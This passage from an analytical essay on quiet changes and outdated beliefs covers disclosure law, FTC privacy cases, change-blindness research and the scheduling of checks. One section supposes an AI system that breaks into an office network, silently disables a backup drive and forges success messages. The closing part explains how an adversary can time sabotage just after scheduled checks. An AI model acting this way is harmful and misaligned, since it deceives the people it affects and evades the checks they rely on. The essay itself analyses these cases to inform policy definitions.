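Quiet changes can also cause a harm that is easy to miss in Ines's story alone. Amico-Korby and colleagues judge surroundings by the sort of people who use them, and people of every sort rely on the persistence assumption. That assumption is reliable only as long as most changes leave some sign. One quiet act of sabotage hardly affects it, but a firm that keeps altering its service without notice makes it less reliable for all its customers, including those whose beliefs happen to have stayed true.

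## How law and AI policy treat undisclosed change

A judge can usually settle a dispute about a hidden change by deciding whether the person who knew about it had to disclose it, without deciding whether anyone was manipulated. The duty to disclose depends mostly on what that person had said earlier and what dealings the two parties had. American consumer regulators treat companies similarly. Rules about AI more often rely on a definition of manipulation, so whether they cover someone like Ines depends on their exact wording.

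### The doctor who fell ill

In January 1934 a Dr O'Flanagan, who was selling his medical practice, truthfully told the buyers that it took in £2,000 a year. He then became ill, and by May the takings had fallen from about £38 a week to £5. The buyers signed the contract that month without hearing about this, and later asked the courts to undo the sale, a remedy called rescission.

They lost at trial but won in the Court of Appeal in *With v O'Flanagan* (1936). Lord Wright reasoned that a statement made to induce someone to sign a contract is a "continuing representation", which stays in effect until the signing. O'Flanagan's figure therefore still counted as his statement in May, when he knew it was false. According to the summary in Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Interactive key cases*, his failure to correct it amounted to misrepresentation.

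The buyers' belief was out of date in the same way as Ines's. Although O'Flanagan hadn't chosen to fall ill, it was enough for the court that he had made the statement, knew it had stopped being true, and let the buyers sign in reliance on it. The court didn't ask whether he had given them any new evidence after January or whether he wanted them to be wrong.

Lord Wright's reasoning resembles the view that beliefs have dates built into their contents. A continuing representation is a statement made once but treated as if the speaker repeated it every day until the contract. Bigwood (2005), in *Pre-Contractual Misrepresentation And The Limits Of The Principle In With V. O’Flanagan*, is wary of this legal fiction. He argues that a speaker has made no misrepresentation if his statement was true when he made it and he honestly and reasonably never learned that it had become false. Other legal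 writers hold that such a speaker has made an innocent misrepresentation. The disagreement matters when neither the seller nor the buyer knows of the change, but not when an adversary caused the change, because he knows about it.

Bigwood calls what happened to O'Flanagan's figure "supervening falsification". He distinguishes it from a speaker finding out that his statement was wrong all along, much as Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguish update from revision. In the UK Supreme Court's *Cramaso LLP v Ogilvie-Grant* (2014), the statement was wrong from the start. A Scottish estate had emailed a prospective tenant an estimate of the grouse on its moor, which was too high because the estate had counted birds where they were most numerous. The tenant then set up a partnership to take the lease, and the estate didn't correct the estimate. The court held that the representation could continue until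 the partnership signed, even though the partnership hadn't existed when the estate sent the email.

Bigwood assumes, though, that a statement lapses after a reasonable time unless its own terms end it sooner. This resembles the decay in Pollock's formula, except that a court has to decide whether the statement was still in force on the relevant day, while the formula can reduce the statement's support gradually.

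### Speaking first and then keeping quiet

American courts often follow the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the common law. Section 551 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies when a party to a business transaction makes a true statement and later learns something that he knows will make it untrue or misleading. He must disclose what he learned before the deal goes through. If he knows the other party is relying on the statement and says nothing, the law treats him as if he had known it was false when he made it.

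A Delaware judge applied this rule to a sale of Wayport shares. A shareholder named Stewart was selling to Trellis, an investment firm with a partner on Wayport's board, and worried that Trellis knew more than he did. On 8 June 2007 Trellis's managing partner emailed him that the firm was "not aware of any bluebirds of happiness in the Wayport world", which was true. Three weeks later Wayport agreed to sell some patents to Cisco for $9.5 million, and by 2 July the partner on the board knew. Trellis didn't tell Stewart, who sold it 100,000 shares for $2.50 each in September. About a year later AT&T bought Wayport for $7.20 a share.

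The judge found Trellis liable for fraud and set the damages at about $470,000, the difference in price on 100,000 shares, plus interest. NEA, another investor that had also bought shares from the plaintiffs, was not liable for fraud because it had never told them anything and so had no earlier statement to update.

Trellis stood to gain from Stewart's outdated belief, much as the adversary does in the reliance case. The judge inferred that Trellis's partner on the board kept quiet because he knew that disclosure would endanger the purchase. But Trellis hadn't made the change, and nothing was wrong with selling patents to Cisco, so its only wrong was staying silent.

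That makes causation easier to establish than in Ines's case, where the answer depends on what we compare the quiet sabotage with. In the Delaware case, Trellis's duty to speak settled the comparison, so the judge asked what Stewart would have done if Trellis had spoken. He found that Stewart would have stopped the sale, spent months extracting information from the company, and still held his shares when AT&T made its offer.

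The duty can also arise when the belief rests on what someone saw. Page's *Sec 391 Duty To Disclose Subsequent Change Of Fact*, from an older American treatise on contracts, gives the example of a buyer who inspects the place where a stream crosses the land for sale. If the stream then begins to cut into the land, the seller has to tell him. Ines also relied on her own inspection. If a storage firm had let her run a test restore on 1 March to persuade her to sign up, and the drive had died before she signed, the firm would have been in the seller's position.

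W. Page Keeton, an American legal scholar whom Bigwood cites, compared the duty to a golfer's. A golfer who hits a ball towards an empty green has done nothing wrong, but he has to shout a warning if another player then steps out of a bunker into its path.

### Covering something up

Concealment falls under a separate rule, section 160 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. Amara's *Nondisclosure (Revised)*, a lecture on American contract law, explains that the section applies when one party does something likely to keep the other from learning a fact. The law then treats him as if he had said the fact doesn't exist. In an example from Chest of Books' *Sec 284 Active Concealment*, the owner of a nearly exhausted mine covers part of the diggings with boards and earth. A buyer can have the contract set aside for fraud, even though the owner has said nothing about how much ore remains.

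This rule fits the clumsy saboteur who glues the drive's cracked casing. If he were selling her the drive, gluing it would count as stating that the casing was sound. The rule fits the more skilful saboteur less well, because he never leaves a crack to cover. One could argue that he concealed the damage by choosing a method likely to keep her from learning that the drive was dead. But the mine owner first dug and then hid the digging, whereas the skilful saboteur's single act does the damage and leaves no sign of it.

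A victim's carelessness doesn't necessarily excuse the person who misled her. In one case in the Oxford University Press summaries, a solicitor told a prospective partner that his practice brought in about £300 a year. He also offered papers that would have proved the figure wrong, which the prospective partner didn't read. The Court of Appeal held that the prospective partner had still relied on the misrepresentation, although a court might now reduce his damages for not looking. So if a firm had assured Ines that her backups were running, it couldn't defend itself simply by pointing out that she ignored the missing messages.

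### What a stranger owes her

All these rules depend on a statement, an inspection or some other dealing between the parties. The adversary who ruins Ines's drive is a stranger who isn't selling her anything, and he told her nothing on 1 March, so he has no earlier statement to correct. Lord Wright himself accepted that a person negotiating a contract who has said nothing may normally stay silent. According to JD Supra's report on a Texas case, courts there generally find no duty to disclose unless the parties have a fiduciary or confidential relationship, and the Texas Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected section 551.

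The law can hold the adversary liable for damaging Ines's property, breaking into her office and extortion, whatever she believed about her backups. It would treat him in much the same way if he had smashed the drive in front of her. He left her relying on a dead drive for 83 days, which affects how much harm he did but isn't a separate breach of a duty to inform her.

The forged messages change this, because each one is a false statement. Under the Delaware test for fraud, he must have known it was false and meant to induce Ines to act or refrain from acting, and she must have justifiably relied on it and suffered loss as a result. Leaving a dead drive in the cupboard counts as refraining from acting. Reliance is the doubtful element, since she might have done nothing even if the messages had stopped. The same difficulty arises in the philosophers' test of whether he caused her to persist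 in her belief.

A firm that Ines pays to store her backups is not a stranger to her, but the duty to correct earlier statements applies before a deal closes. If the firm quietly stops making copies four months after she signs up, she has to rely on the contract's promises or on consumer protection laws.

### Settings that stopped working

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its 2011 complaint against Facebook concerned a change of this kind. According to the final version of the complaint, in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, Facebook changed its privacy policy in November 2009 to make certain information "publicly available", including each user's name, profile picture, gender, list of friends and the pages they followed. It began applying the change on about 8 December.

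Many users had already restricted who could see this information. About 586,000 had blocked their friends' applications from reading any of their profile, and about 2.5 million whose profiles strangers could find by searching had hidden their profile picture. The change overrode these choices. By mid-December, someone who remembered limiting her friend list to "Only Friends" in the summer had an outdated belief about who could see it. Facebook soon brought back a setting for the list but put it in a different place, where the FTC alleged it was effectively hidden.

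Facebook did tell users that something was changing, and made them all click through several pages called the Privacy Wizard. There it promised "more control" and let users choose between recommended settings and their "Old Settings" for ten kinds of information. It also mentioned that some information, such as names and current cities, would be publicly available. According to the complaint, Facebook didn't adequately disclose that the old restrictions on the newly public information would stop working. A user who chose her old settings throughout could reasonably have thought that nothing had changed.

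The FTC charged that Facebook's inadequate disclosure of this change was deceptive, given its promise of more control. It also charged that the change was unfair because Facebook had applied it, without users' informed consent, to information it already held. Under the federal statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Neither charge required proof that Facebook wanted users to be mistaken or that its plans depended on their staying mistaken.

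Another charge in the same complaint involved a belief that was false from the start, unlike the beliefs that the December change made stale. Facebook told users that they could restrict their profiles to friends, but in many instances applications that those friends used could read the information anyway. The FTC called this deceptive too, and needed only to compare what Facebook promised with what the settings did. To show that the December change was deceptive, it had to compare the settings before and after, and examine what the company told users in between.

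Facebook settled in November 2011, so no court ruled on these charges. *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*, by EPIC, a privacy group that had pressed the FTC to act, stresses that the company didn't warn users of the change. The FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) records that the agency later alleged Facebook had violated the order that followed the settlement. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion over those allegations.

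### Quiet changes to the terms

In February 2024 the FTC published a warning titled *AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*. It concerned companies that had promised to limit how they used customers' data and now wanted to train AI on it. Such a company might rewrite its privacy policy and apply the new version to data it already had. The FTC added that some might do this "surreptitiously" to avoid a backlash, in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training*.

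Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024), a law firm's commentary, distinguishes unfairness from deception. A company acts unfairly if it makes a material change retroactively without customers' consent. It also acts deceptively if it promised to tell customers about material changes and didn't. On this reading, the deception is the broken promise to give notice, so the FTC needn't decide what any particular customer believed about her data.

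The FTC's idea of a quiet change is broader than the one in Ines's story. The company posts its new policy on a website where any customer could read it, whereas the adversary puts no notice on the cupboard. Yet the FTC was prepared to call such an amendment surreptitious, because a customer who read the old policy has no particular reason to read it again. Posting the new terms is inadequate because customers assume the old ones still apply. This persistence assumption also weakens the argument that a person who makes a quiet change does no wrong as long as he leaves the victim able to check, at least where he had promised not to make the change.

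The FTC's warning was cautiously worded ("may be unfair or deceptive") and applied a two-decade-old theory; it wasn't a new rule. According to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), the FTC pointed to its case against Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had changed its privacy policy to let it share customers' data with others, without notifying customers or getting their consent. In 2023 the agency brought a similar case against the genetic testing company 1Health.io, formerly Vitagene, over a retroactive change that let it share data more widely.

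### Definitions written for AI

Suppose Ines's adversary is an AI system that has access to her office network and also has no contract with her. Rules about AI could still cover what it does, since several of them deal with manipulation whether or not the system has a duty to disclose. Whether they cover a stale belief depends on what effect the manipulation must have on the person.

Early research definitions of deception depended on how the deceived person responds. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, borrowed its account from biologists who study animal signals. One party deceives another if the second registers something from the first and responds in a way that benefits the first. The response must also be one that would be appropriate if the signal meant something that is in fact false. The account doesn't require intent, and a withheld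 signal can count.

The forged messages fit this account if they are the reason Ines doesn't act. The by-product case doesn't fit, because a thief gains nothing from how she responds. The reliance case depends on whether the adversary's silence is a signal. A stranger's silence is hardly a signal, since Ines isn't expecting to hear from him. But if the AI system were the assistant that looks after her backups, she would reasonably take its silence to mean that they were fine. So this definition draws nearly the same line as the law, which distinguishes Trellis from NEA because only Trellis had spoken.

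Kenton and colleagues define manipulation more narrowly in one respect. The person must again register something from the system and respond in a way that benefits it, but she must do so because the system has bypassed her reasoning, led her to adopt a faulty mental state, or put her under pressure. Ines's trust in the drive in the reliance case meets none of these conditions, though her ransom payment qualifies because she pays under pressure. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, also associates manipulation with bypassing a person's capacity to reason, and Ines's reasoning is sound.

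The European Union's AI Act has binding force, and Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025. It prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using certain AI systems, so it is addressed to people and companies rather than to the system. The prohibition has several parts:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
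3. She thereby takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or others.

The article doesn't mention beliefs. In the reliance case, the adversary arguably does impair Ines's ability to make an informed decision about her backups, because her most important piece of information is out of date. The first part of the article is harder to apply because the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which are not binding, explain deceptive techniques in terms of presenting false or misleading information, and an AI system that silently wipes a drive presents no information. The third part is also harder to apply, because Ines would have left her backups alone even if the system had never touched them.

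The article's wording closely follows the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which supports a broader reading of "decision". Under the directive, a consumer's decision can be a decision not to act, so doing nothing about the drive could qualify. The directive also covers traders who omit information a consumer needs. Article 5(1)(a) adopts the wording about distorted behaviour and informed decisions but has no separate provision on omissions, so a provider that silently stopped making Ines's backups would be easier to pursue under the directive.

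Developers' own safety frameworks set capability levels at which a company should take extra precautions, rather than judging individual acts. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of their interactions with it, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Ines, however, keeps her belief and never interacts with the system. Even the forged messages fit poorly, because their purpose is to stop her belief from changing.

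OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk category and described it as convincing people to change their beliefs or act on what a model produces. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the tracked categories and left it to other policies, such as rules on how customers may use the models.

The table applies the wordings to Ines's trust in the drive, leaving aside any ransom and any question of scale.

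| Wording | What must happen to the person | By-product case | Reliance case | Cover-up case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues on deception (2021) | She responds to a signal in a way that benefits the deceiver | No | Only if silence counts as a signal | Yes, if the messages keep her from acting |
| Kenton and colleagues on manipulation (2021) | The same, through bypassed reasoning, a faulty mental state or pressure | No | No | Yes, if the messages keep her from acting |
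| OpenAI (2023) | A model convinces her to change her beliefs or to act | No | No | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Impaired ability to make an informed decision, and a different decision | No | Doubtful | Yes, if she would otherwise have replaced the drive |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Changed beliefs and changed behaviour | No | No | Not on a literal reading |

All of these wordings require more than that the person be less able to make an informed decision. A wording that required only this would cover the reliance case most easily, but it would have to exclude a great deal of ordinary secrecy. For example, a company that doesn't announce next month's price cut also leaves its customers less able to decide when to buy. The legal rules avoid this problem because their first test is whether anyone had promised or said something that made silence misleading.

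AI safety frameworks still cover a system that ruins backups, even though it falls outside their definitions of manipulation. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks both had separate thresholds for cyberattacks, and the ability to get into an office network and quietly disable a drive belongs under those. The thresholds are based on the damage a model could do or help others do, so they would apply equally if Ines found out about the disabled drive the same day.

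## How often people notice that something has changed

Ines loses her files because she learns about the drive on 1 June. If she had learned about it on 10 March, she would have bought a new one. How soon she finds out depends partly on how well people notice changes without help. Psychologists have studied this mainly with changes that happen in front of the person, and even then people often miss changes that are obvious once pointed out, a failure called *change blindness*.

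### The stranger behind the door

Simons and Levin describe the best-known experiment in *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (1998). An experimenter with a map stopped 15 pedestrians on the campus of Cornell University and asked each for directions to a nearby building. After 10 or 15 seconds, two people carrying a door passed between them. The experimenter took hold of the door and left with it, while one of the carriers stayed behind with an identical map and kept asking for directions. The door blocked the pedestrian's view for about a second. The first man and his replacement wore different clothes, differed in height by about 5 centimetres and had clearly different voices.

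Seven of the 15 noticed. The others carried on giving directions, and when the experimenter asked whether anything unusual had happened, most pedestrians said that the people with the door had been rude.

All seven who noticed were students of about the same age as the experimenters, and everyone who missed the switch was older. Simons and Levin suspected that people look closely at members of their own social group but see others mainly as examples of a type. So the same two men dressed as construction workers and stopped 12 students. Only four reported the switch. Five missed it, and three claimed to have noticed when asked directly but couldn't describe any difference. One woman who missed it said she had simply seen a construction worker.

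The samples are small, and with 15 people the true rate of noticing could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to three quarters. The social-group explanation is less certain than the basic finding, because a hard hat hides some of the features that distinguish one man from another.

People also miss changes like this in films and photographs. In an earlier study by the same pair, 40 people watched short films in which a different actor took over when the camera cut to a new view, and a third of them noticed. In a 1996 experiment by John Grimes, two people in a photograph exchanged heads as the viewer's eyes moved, and half of the viewers missed it. Nobody had replicated Grimes's work until recently, according to *Change detection and saccades*, which repeats it with new pictures in laboratories in Florida and Hong Kong.

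A sudden change within sight normally causes a flicker or movement that draws the eye. In each of these cases, a door, a cut or an eye movement masks that signal. Ines's adversary doesn't need to mask it, because Ines is never in the room when the change happens.

### Changes in full view

People can also miss a change even when nothing interrupts their view, if it is slow enough. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) made 12-second films in which one photograph gradually dissolved into another. The two were identical except that an object had appeared, vanished or changed colour. A chimney might fade from a roof, for example. Viewers knew that something would change, searched for it throughout, and then clicked where they thought it had happened.

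Other viewers saw the first photograph for about 11 seconds, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered photograph. A third group saw only one photograph from each pair and guessed what the experimenters might alter. The experiment with objects had 35 participants, and the one with colours had 36. Nine more people saw one picture replace the other instantly, as a check that the changes were large enough to see.

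| How the picture changed | Found the object that appeared or vanished | Found the change of colour |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly, with no interruption | 97% | 92% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| During a blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| Guess from a single picture | 16% | 20% |

For objects, the difference between gradual and interrupted changes could easily be due to chance. For colours, people did worse when they could watch the whole change than when a blank screen hid it, though the result only just reached statistical significance. Simons and colleagues think changes to objects may have been easier to notice because a half-faded chimney looks wrong in itself, whereas a wall halfway from green to blue looks ordinary.

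If people who saw nothing guessed as well as the group in the last row, who could only guess, then only about 14 percent really saw a gradual change of colour. The objects that appeared or disappeared took up between 0.4 and 9.5 percent of the picture, and their size made no reliable difference to how easy the changes were to find.

A company that wants to make a service worse without complaints could therefore do it in small steps, each of which might also be too small to show up in a comparison with the day before. But *A novel semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* points out that there is less evidence on slow changes than on interrupted ones, and 12 seconds is short compared with the time a belief usually takes to become outdated.

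### What people expect to notice

Simons and Levin described the door experiment to a class of 50 psychology students and asked who would notice that the stranger had become someone else. All of them put their hands up.

More careful studies than a show of hands have found the same confidence. In 2000 Daniel Levin and three colleagues asked people to predict whether they would notice changes that other people had already faced in experiments. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) reports that people predicted 83 percent success with changes that only 11 percent had detected. People still overestimated their success when asked about two views more than an hour apart. In later work, fewer than 15 percent of people asked for their reasons mentioned memory, and some said that the changes would "just pop out".

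Beck and colleagues then tested whether the error extends to people who are looking for changes. They used photographs of rooms and tables containing between 4 and 11 objects, in which one object turned into another while the screen went blank for a fifth of a second. Of 175 students, 102 were not told to expect a change. These students searched the picture for a pair of glasses that wasn't there, and one object changed when they finished. Only 38 percent could say what it had become. The share was 65 percent with four objects, 41 percent with seven and 9 percent with ten.

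Another group knew that changes were coming, and 91 percent of its members found most of them. Two further groups saw each change marked with arrows and predicted whether they would have spotted it without the arrows.

People who imagined searching for a change predicted fairly accurately how well they would do. They expected to succeed on 71 percent of trials, and people who actually searched succeeded on 78 percent. But among those who imagined being taken by surprise, 83 percent expected to notice most of the changes, while only 38 percent of the people actually shown an unexpected change noticed it. People therefore overrate what they will notice when they aren't trying, rather than their eyesight in general.

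The people who made the predictions were not the people who were tested, so these figures show that a group is overconfident but not which of its members are. Smilek, Eastwood and colleagues (2007), in *Metacognitive errors in change detection*, raise the broader and reasonable objection that the research misses a gap between the laboratory and life. A student judging an odd event in a photograph may have only a hunch to go on, whereas someone who has often come home to find a plant dead may know that she doesn't notice plants.

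In a second experiment, Beck and colleagues tried to help people see the difference. They gave 44 students fuller instructions and asked some of them to make predictions for both kinds of task, so that they could compare. The students now expected to do about 11 percentage points better when looking for a change than when not. The real difference in the first experiment had been 53 points. Telling students that they would be busy hunting for glasses barely changed their predictions.

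### Searching for what is hardly ever there

Suppose Ines does look. Every morning she opens the report from her backup program, and it records a success. After a few hundred of these, she may only skim the one that matters.

Airport screeners and radiologists have the same problem, since almost every bag is harmless and almost every scan is healthy. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 picture in 100 did. Wolfe and his colleagues proposed that people give up each search sooner after a long run of pictures without a tool.

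In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many searchers had seen the tool but had already pressed the key for "nothing there". They gave 20 young adults 1,400 pictures each and let half of the participants press another key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows the percentage of tools missed.

| Pictures with a tool | No chance to correct | With corrections |
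|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The people with the extra key at first made about as many mistakes as the others, but then caught most of them. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity mainly makes people answer too fast, and that rarity may matter little in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. But when Wolfe's group penalised people for answering quickly, the misses stayed fairly high, though Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the penalty had slowed the search itself.

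Evidence from real work favours Wolfe. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists were experts and were not rushing through 1,400 pictures, but they missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

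Mitroff and Biggs later found a larger effect in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the forbidden items that turned up more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that turned up less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players were searching for 78 kinds of item at once, so they may have learned to concentrate on the common ones.

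One failure in three years of nightly reports is a rate of about 0.09 percent, which would put it among the items that players mostly missed. But a screener sees each bag only once, whereas Ines would have another chance to notice a dead drive, because an accurate program would report it again the next night. Even if she had a 73 percent chance of overlooking each report, independent of the others, she would have less than a 5 percent chance of overlooking ten in a row. She is therefore most likely to miss a rare change when it leaves a single trace, such as one notice of new terms or one unfamiliar login in a long list, and the forger in the cover-up case leaves no trace at all.

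### The smaller carton

Grocery purchases provide evidence about noticing outside the laboratory. A manufacturer can raise the price of ice cream openly, or keep the price and put less in the carton. If shoppers paid equal attention to both changes, the two would have similar effects on sales. Using records of household purchases in Chicago, Metin Çakır and Joseph Balagtas (2014) estimated in *Consumer Response to Package Downsizing* that a 1% cut in carton size reduced demand only about a quarter as much as a 1% price rise.

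Shoppers can overlook a reduction in weight even when the new weight is printed on the carton, because noticing the change also requires remembering the old weight, and few people memorise the weight of ice cream. A change in price is easier to notice because shoppers look at the price on every visit and often have a rough idea of what it used to be.

Sales figures alone don't prove that shoppers were unaware. Some may have noticed and not minded, or even preferred a carton that fits in the freezer. But people do seem to mind when they know. In *Shrinkflation Aversion* (2024), Ioannis Evangelidis found that people consider shrinking a package less fair than raising the price by an equivalent amount. This is consistent with the sales figures if many of the shoppers who kept buying hadn't noticed the smaller size.

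Since July 2024, French law has required larger supermarkets to display a notice for two months when a product has shrunk and its price per kilogram or litre has risen. Researchers could use this rule to test whether shoppers notice shrinkage on their own. If sales hold steady when a product shrinks but fall when the notice appears, many buyers hadn't noticed the change. If sales don't fall after the notice appears, buyers already knew, didn't care, or ignored the notice too. A study would have to rule out the last possibility, perhaps by asking shoppers at the till what the notice said.

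### Failing to see and failing to compare

The shopper with the carton has all the facts about the present but nothing to compare them with. The pedestrians at Cornell may seem to have lacked more than that, as if they had never taken in what the first man looked like. Some psychologists drew this conclusion from change blindness, arguing that people keep hardly any visual detail from one moment to the next.

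Simons and Ambinder (2005) explain in *Change Blindness* that to detect a change, a person needs a record of how things were, a view of how they are, and a comparison of the two. She can miss the change even if her record is perfect, because she may not compare it with what she sees now. In a 2004 experiment by Stephen Mitroff, Simons and Levin, people who had missed a change had the information but hadn't put it together. They could still pick out both the old object and the new one more often than they would have by chance.

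Ines is in this position in the by-product and reliance cases. On 1 June her mailbox has a complete record of when the messages stopped, which she could find by scrolling for two minutes. She missed the change because she never compared April with February, not because she failed to see anything.

The drive in the reliance case presents a different difficulty, because the change would not be visible. She could take the drive out of the cupboard, compare it with a photograph from March and find no difference, so only a test would reveal the change.

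This difference affects what would protect her. A reminder to compare, or a reliable record to compare with, helps if she would otherwise fail to put two facts together, but not if she can't perceive the change by looking. Expertise can help with both. Simons and Ambinder mention a study in which people who knew American football spotted meaningful changes in pictures of games better than novices did, presumably because they knew where to look. Comparing messages wouldn't help her in the cover-up case, since the forged ones match the real ones.

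### Things that nobody is looking at

The percentages from these experiments can't be applied directly to Ines. At the end of each trial, the changed person or object was in front of the participant, who only had to notice the difference. Most stale beliefs are about things out of sight, such as a drive in a cupboard, a clause in a contract or a setting on a website. Someone who tests the drive properly will almost certainly discover that it is dead, but someone who doesn't look at all will find out only by luck. Whether Ines finds out therefore depends mostly on whether she decides to check, which none of these studies measured.

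The research on overconfidence applies better, because people's beliefs about how well they notice changes affect that decision. Pollock's formula gives the drive an 8.4 percent chance of being dead by 1 June. Ines has noticed nothing wrong, but as with an absence of news, how much this should reassure her depends on how likely she would have been to notice.

- If she would have had no chance of noticing, the probability that the drive is dead remains 8.4 percent.
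- If she would have noticed 38 percent of the time, as the unwarned students did, it falls to 5.4 percent.
- If she *thinks* she would have noticed 83 percent of the time, she will put it at 1.5 percent.

Suppose testing the drive takes an afternoon, and Ines considers this worthwhile if the chance of a fault is at least 5 percent. She would run the test if she knew how little she notices, so her overconfidence is the only reason she would skip it.

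Overconfidence does more damage than the misses themselves because it removes the reason to check. A person who knows that she never notices changes can put a date in her diary to test the drive. But someone who notices half of all changes and believes she notices nearly all of them has no reason to do this, and will go on being wrong about the other half. Beck and colleagues give the example of a man who may have taken a purse from a waiting room. If he did take it, a witness who saw nothing disappear, and who is sure she would have seen it, may testify that he took nothing, using her failure to notice as evidence for a false belief.

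The link from overconfidence to not checking is still mostly an inference. The closest to direct evidence is that people noticed gradual colour changes less often than changes interrupted by a blank screen. Simons and colleagues speculate that viewers who could watch the change expected it to catch their attention, so they didn't try to memorise the picture, while viewers who expected a blank screen knew they would have to remember it. One participant in a pilot study worked this out halfway through, and began to study each picture at the start, close both eyes until the film was over, and then compare.

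People who have learned about change blindness might correct for it, and Simons and Ambinder hope that experiencing it will make people more vigilant. But fuller instructions moved the students' predictions only slightly closer to the truth, and nobody can stay vigilant about every drive, contract and setting they rely on. Ines would do better with a test on a fixed date, because she could then discover a change without first suspecting one.

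## How often to check when someone may choose the moment of change

Ines has to decide how often to test her drive and whether to keep the test dates secret. If the drive is only wearing out, the decision depends on how much time and money she can spend on testing. An adversary makes the decision harder because he can time the change around her tests.

### Changes that come by chance

People who run search engines have the same problem on a much larger scale. They keep copies of web pages, the pages change without notice, and each copy stays out of date until a program visits the page again. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, call a copy *fresh* when it matches the original and judge a schedule of visits by its average freshness, the share of time the copy is up to date.

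Ines's belief about the drive can be scored in the same way. Suppose faults strike at random at an average rate of r per day, with the same chance every day whatever happened before. The probability that a drive still works t days after a successful test is then e^(−rt). If she tests every T days and replaces a dead drive at once, the time since her last test runs evenly from 0 to T. Averaging over that interval gives the freshness of her belief:

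(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT).

With one fault every 100 days on average (r = 0.01) and a test every 30 days, her belief is current about 86 percent of the time. This drive is about ten times as likely to fail on any given day as the one in Pollock's formula. At Pollock's rate, monthly tests would keep her belief current 98.5 percent of the time.

Cho and Garcia-Molina also measure the *age* of a copy, which is the time since the original changed, or zero while the copy is fresh. The table gives both measures for the bad drive. Ines's actual interval, from 1 March to 1 June, was 92 days.

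| Days between tests | Belief is current | Average age |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97% | 0.1 days |
| 30 | 86% | 1.4 days |
| 92 | 65% | 11.4 days |

When rT is small, her belief is stale for roughly rT/2 of the time, so halving the interval halves the stale time. If a test causes her c units of trouble and each stale day causes s, her average trouble per day is about c/T + srT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2c/(rs)). Monthly tests of the bad drive are right if a test is as much trouble to her as 4.5 days without a backup. A drive that failed four times as often would justify testing only twice as often.

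Regular tests also do better than irregular ones. Suppose Ines tests at completely random times, still once every 30 days on average. At any moment, her belief is current if the most recent event was a test and stale if it was a fault. Tests come at a rate of 1/30 a day and faults at 1/100, so the chance that the last event was a test is (1/30) / (1/30 + 1/100), or 77 percent. That is nine percentage points lower than with regular tests, because some random tests come too soon after the last one to help much, while other gaps are very long.

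Cho and Garcia-Molina also found that someone with more to check than time to check it may do best to skip whatever changes most often. Suppose one page changes nine times a day and another once a day, and a program can make one visit a day. It should visit the slower page, because that keeps its copy up to date for about a quarter of a day longer. Visiting the faster page would add only about 1/36 of a day, because the new copy soon goes out of date. In a larger example, where five pages changed between one and five times a day and the program could make five visits a day, the best schedule never visited the page that changed most.

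This advice is sensible for a search engine but risky for Ines, because an adversary who knew she followed it would change something she had stopped checking. She could avoid this by aiming for a low average age instead, since the schedule that minimizes age involves checking all five pages almost equally often.

These formulas assume that changes come at random. To test this on web pages, Cho and Garcia-Molina visited about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the predicted curve. Daily visits were too infrequent to give detailed histories of faster pages, and four months was too short for the slowest. Li, Cline and Loguinov (2016), in *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication*, drop the assumption and calculate how stale copies become under other patterns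 of changes and visits. But a pattern of changes that doesn't depend on the schedule of visits is still a poor model of someone who has studied that schedule.

### A change timed to the schedule

Suppose Ines tests the drive every 30 days, starting on 1 March. A fault that is equally likely to occur at any time between tests will go unnoticed for 15 days on average. An adversary who knows the dates will strike just after a test, so that the damage goes unnoticed for the full 30 days. If he ruins the drive on the evening of 1 March, for example, she won't find out until 31 March.

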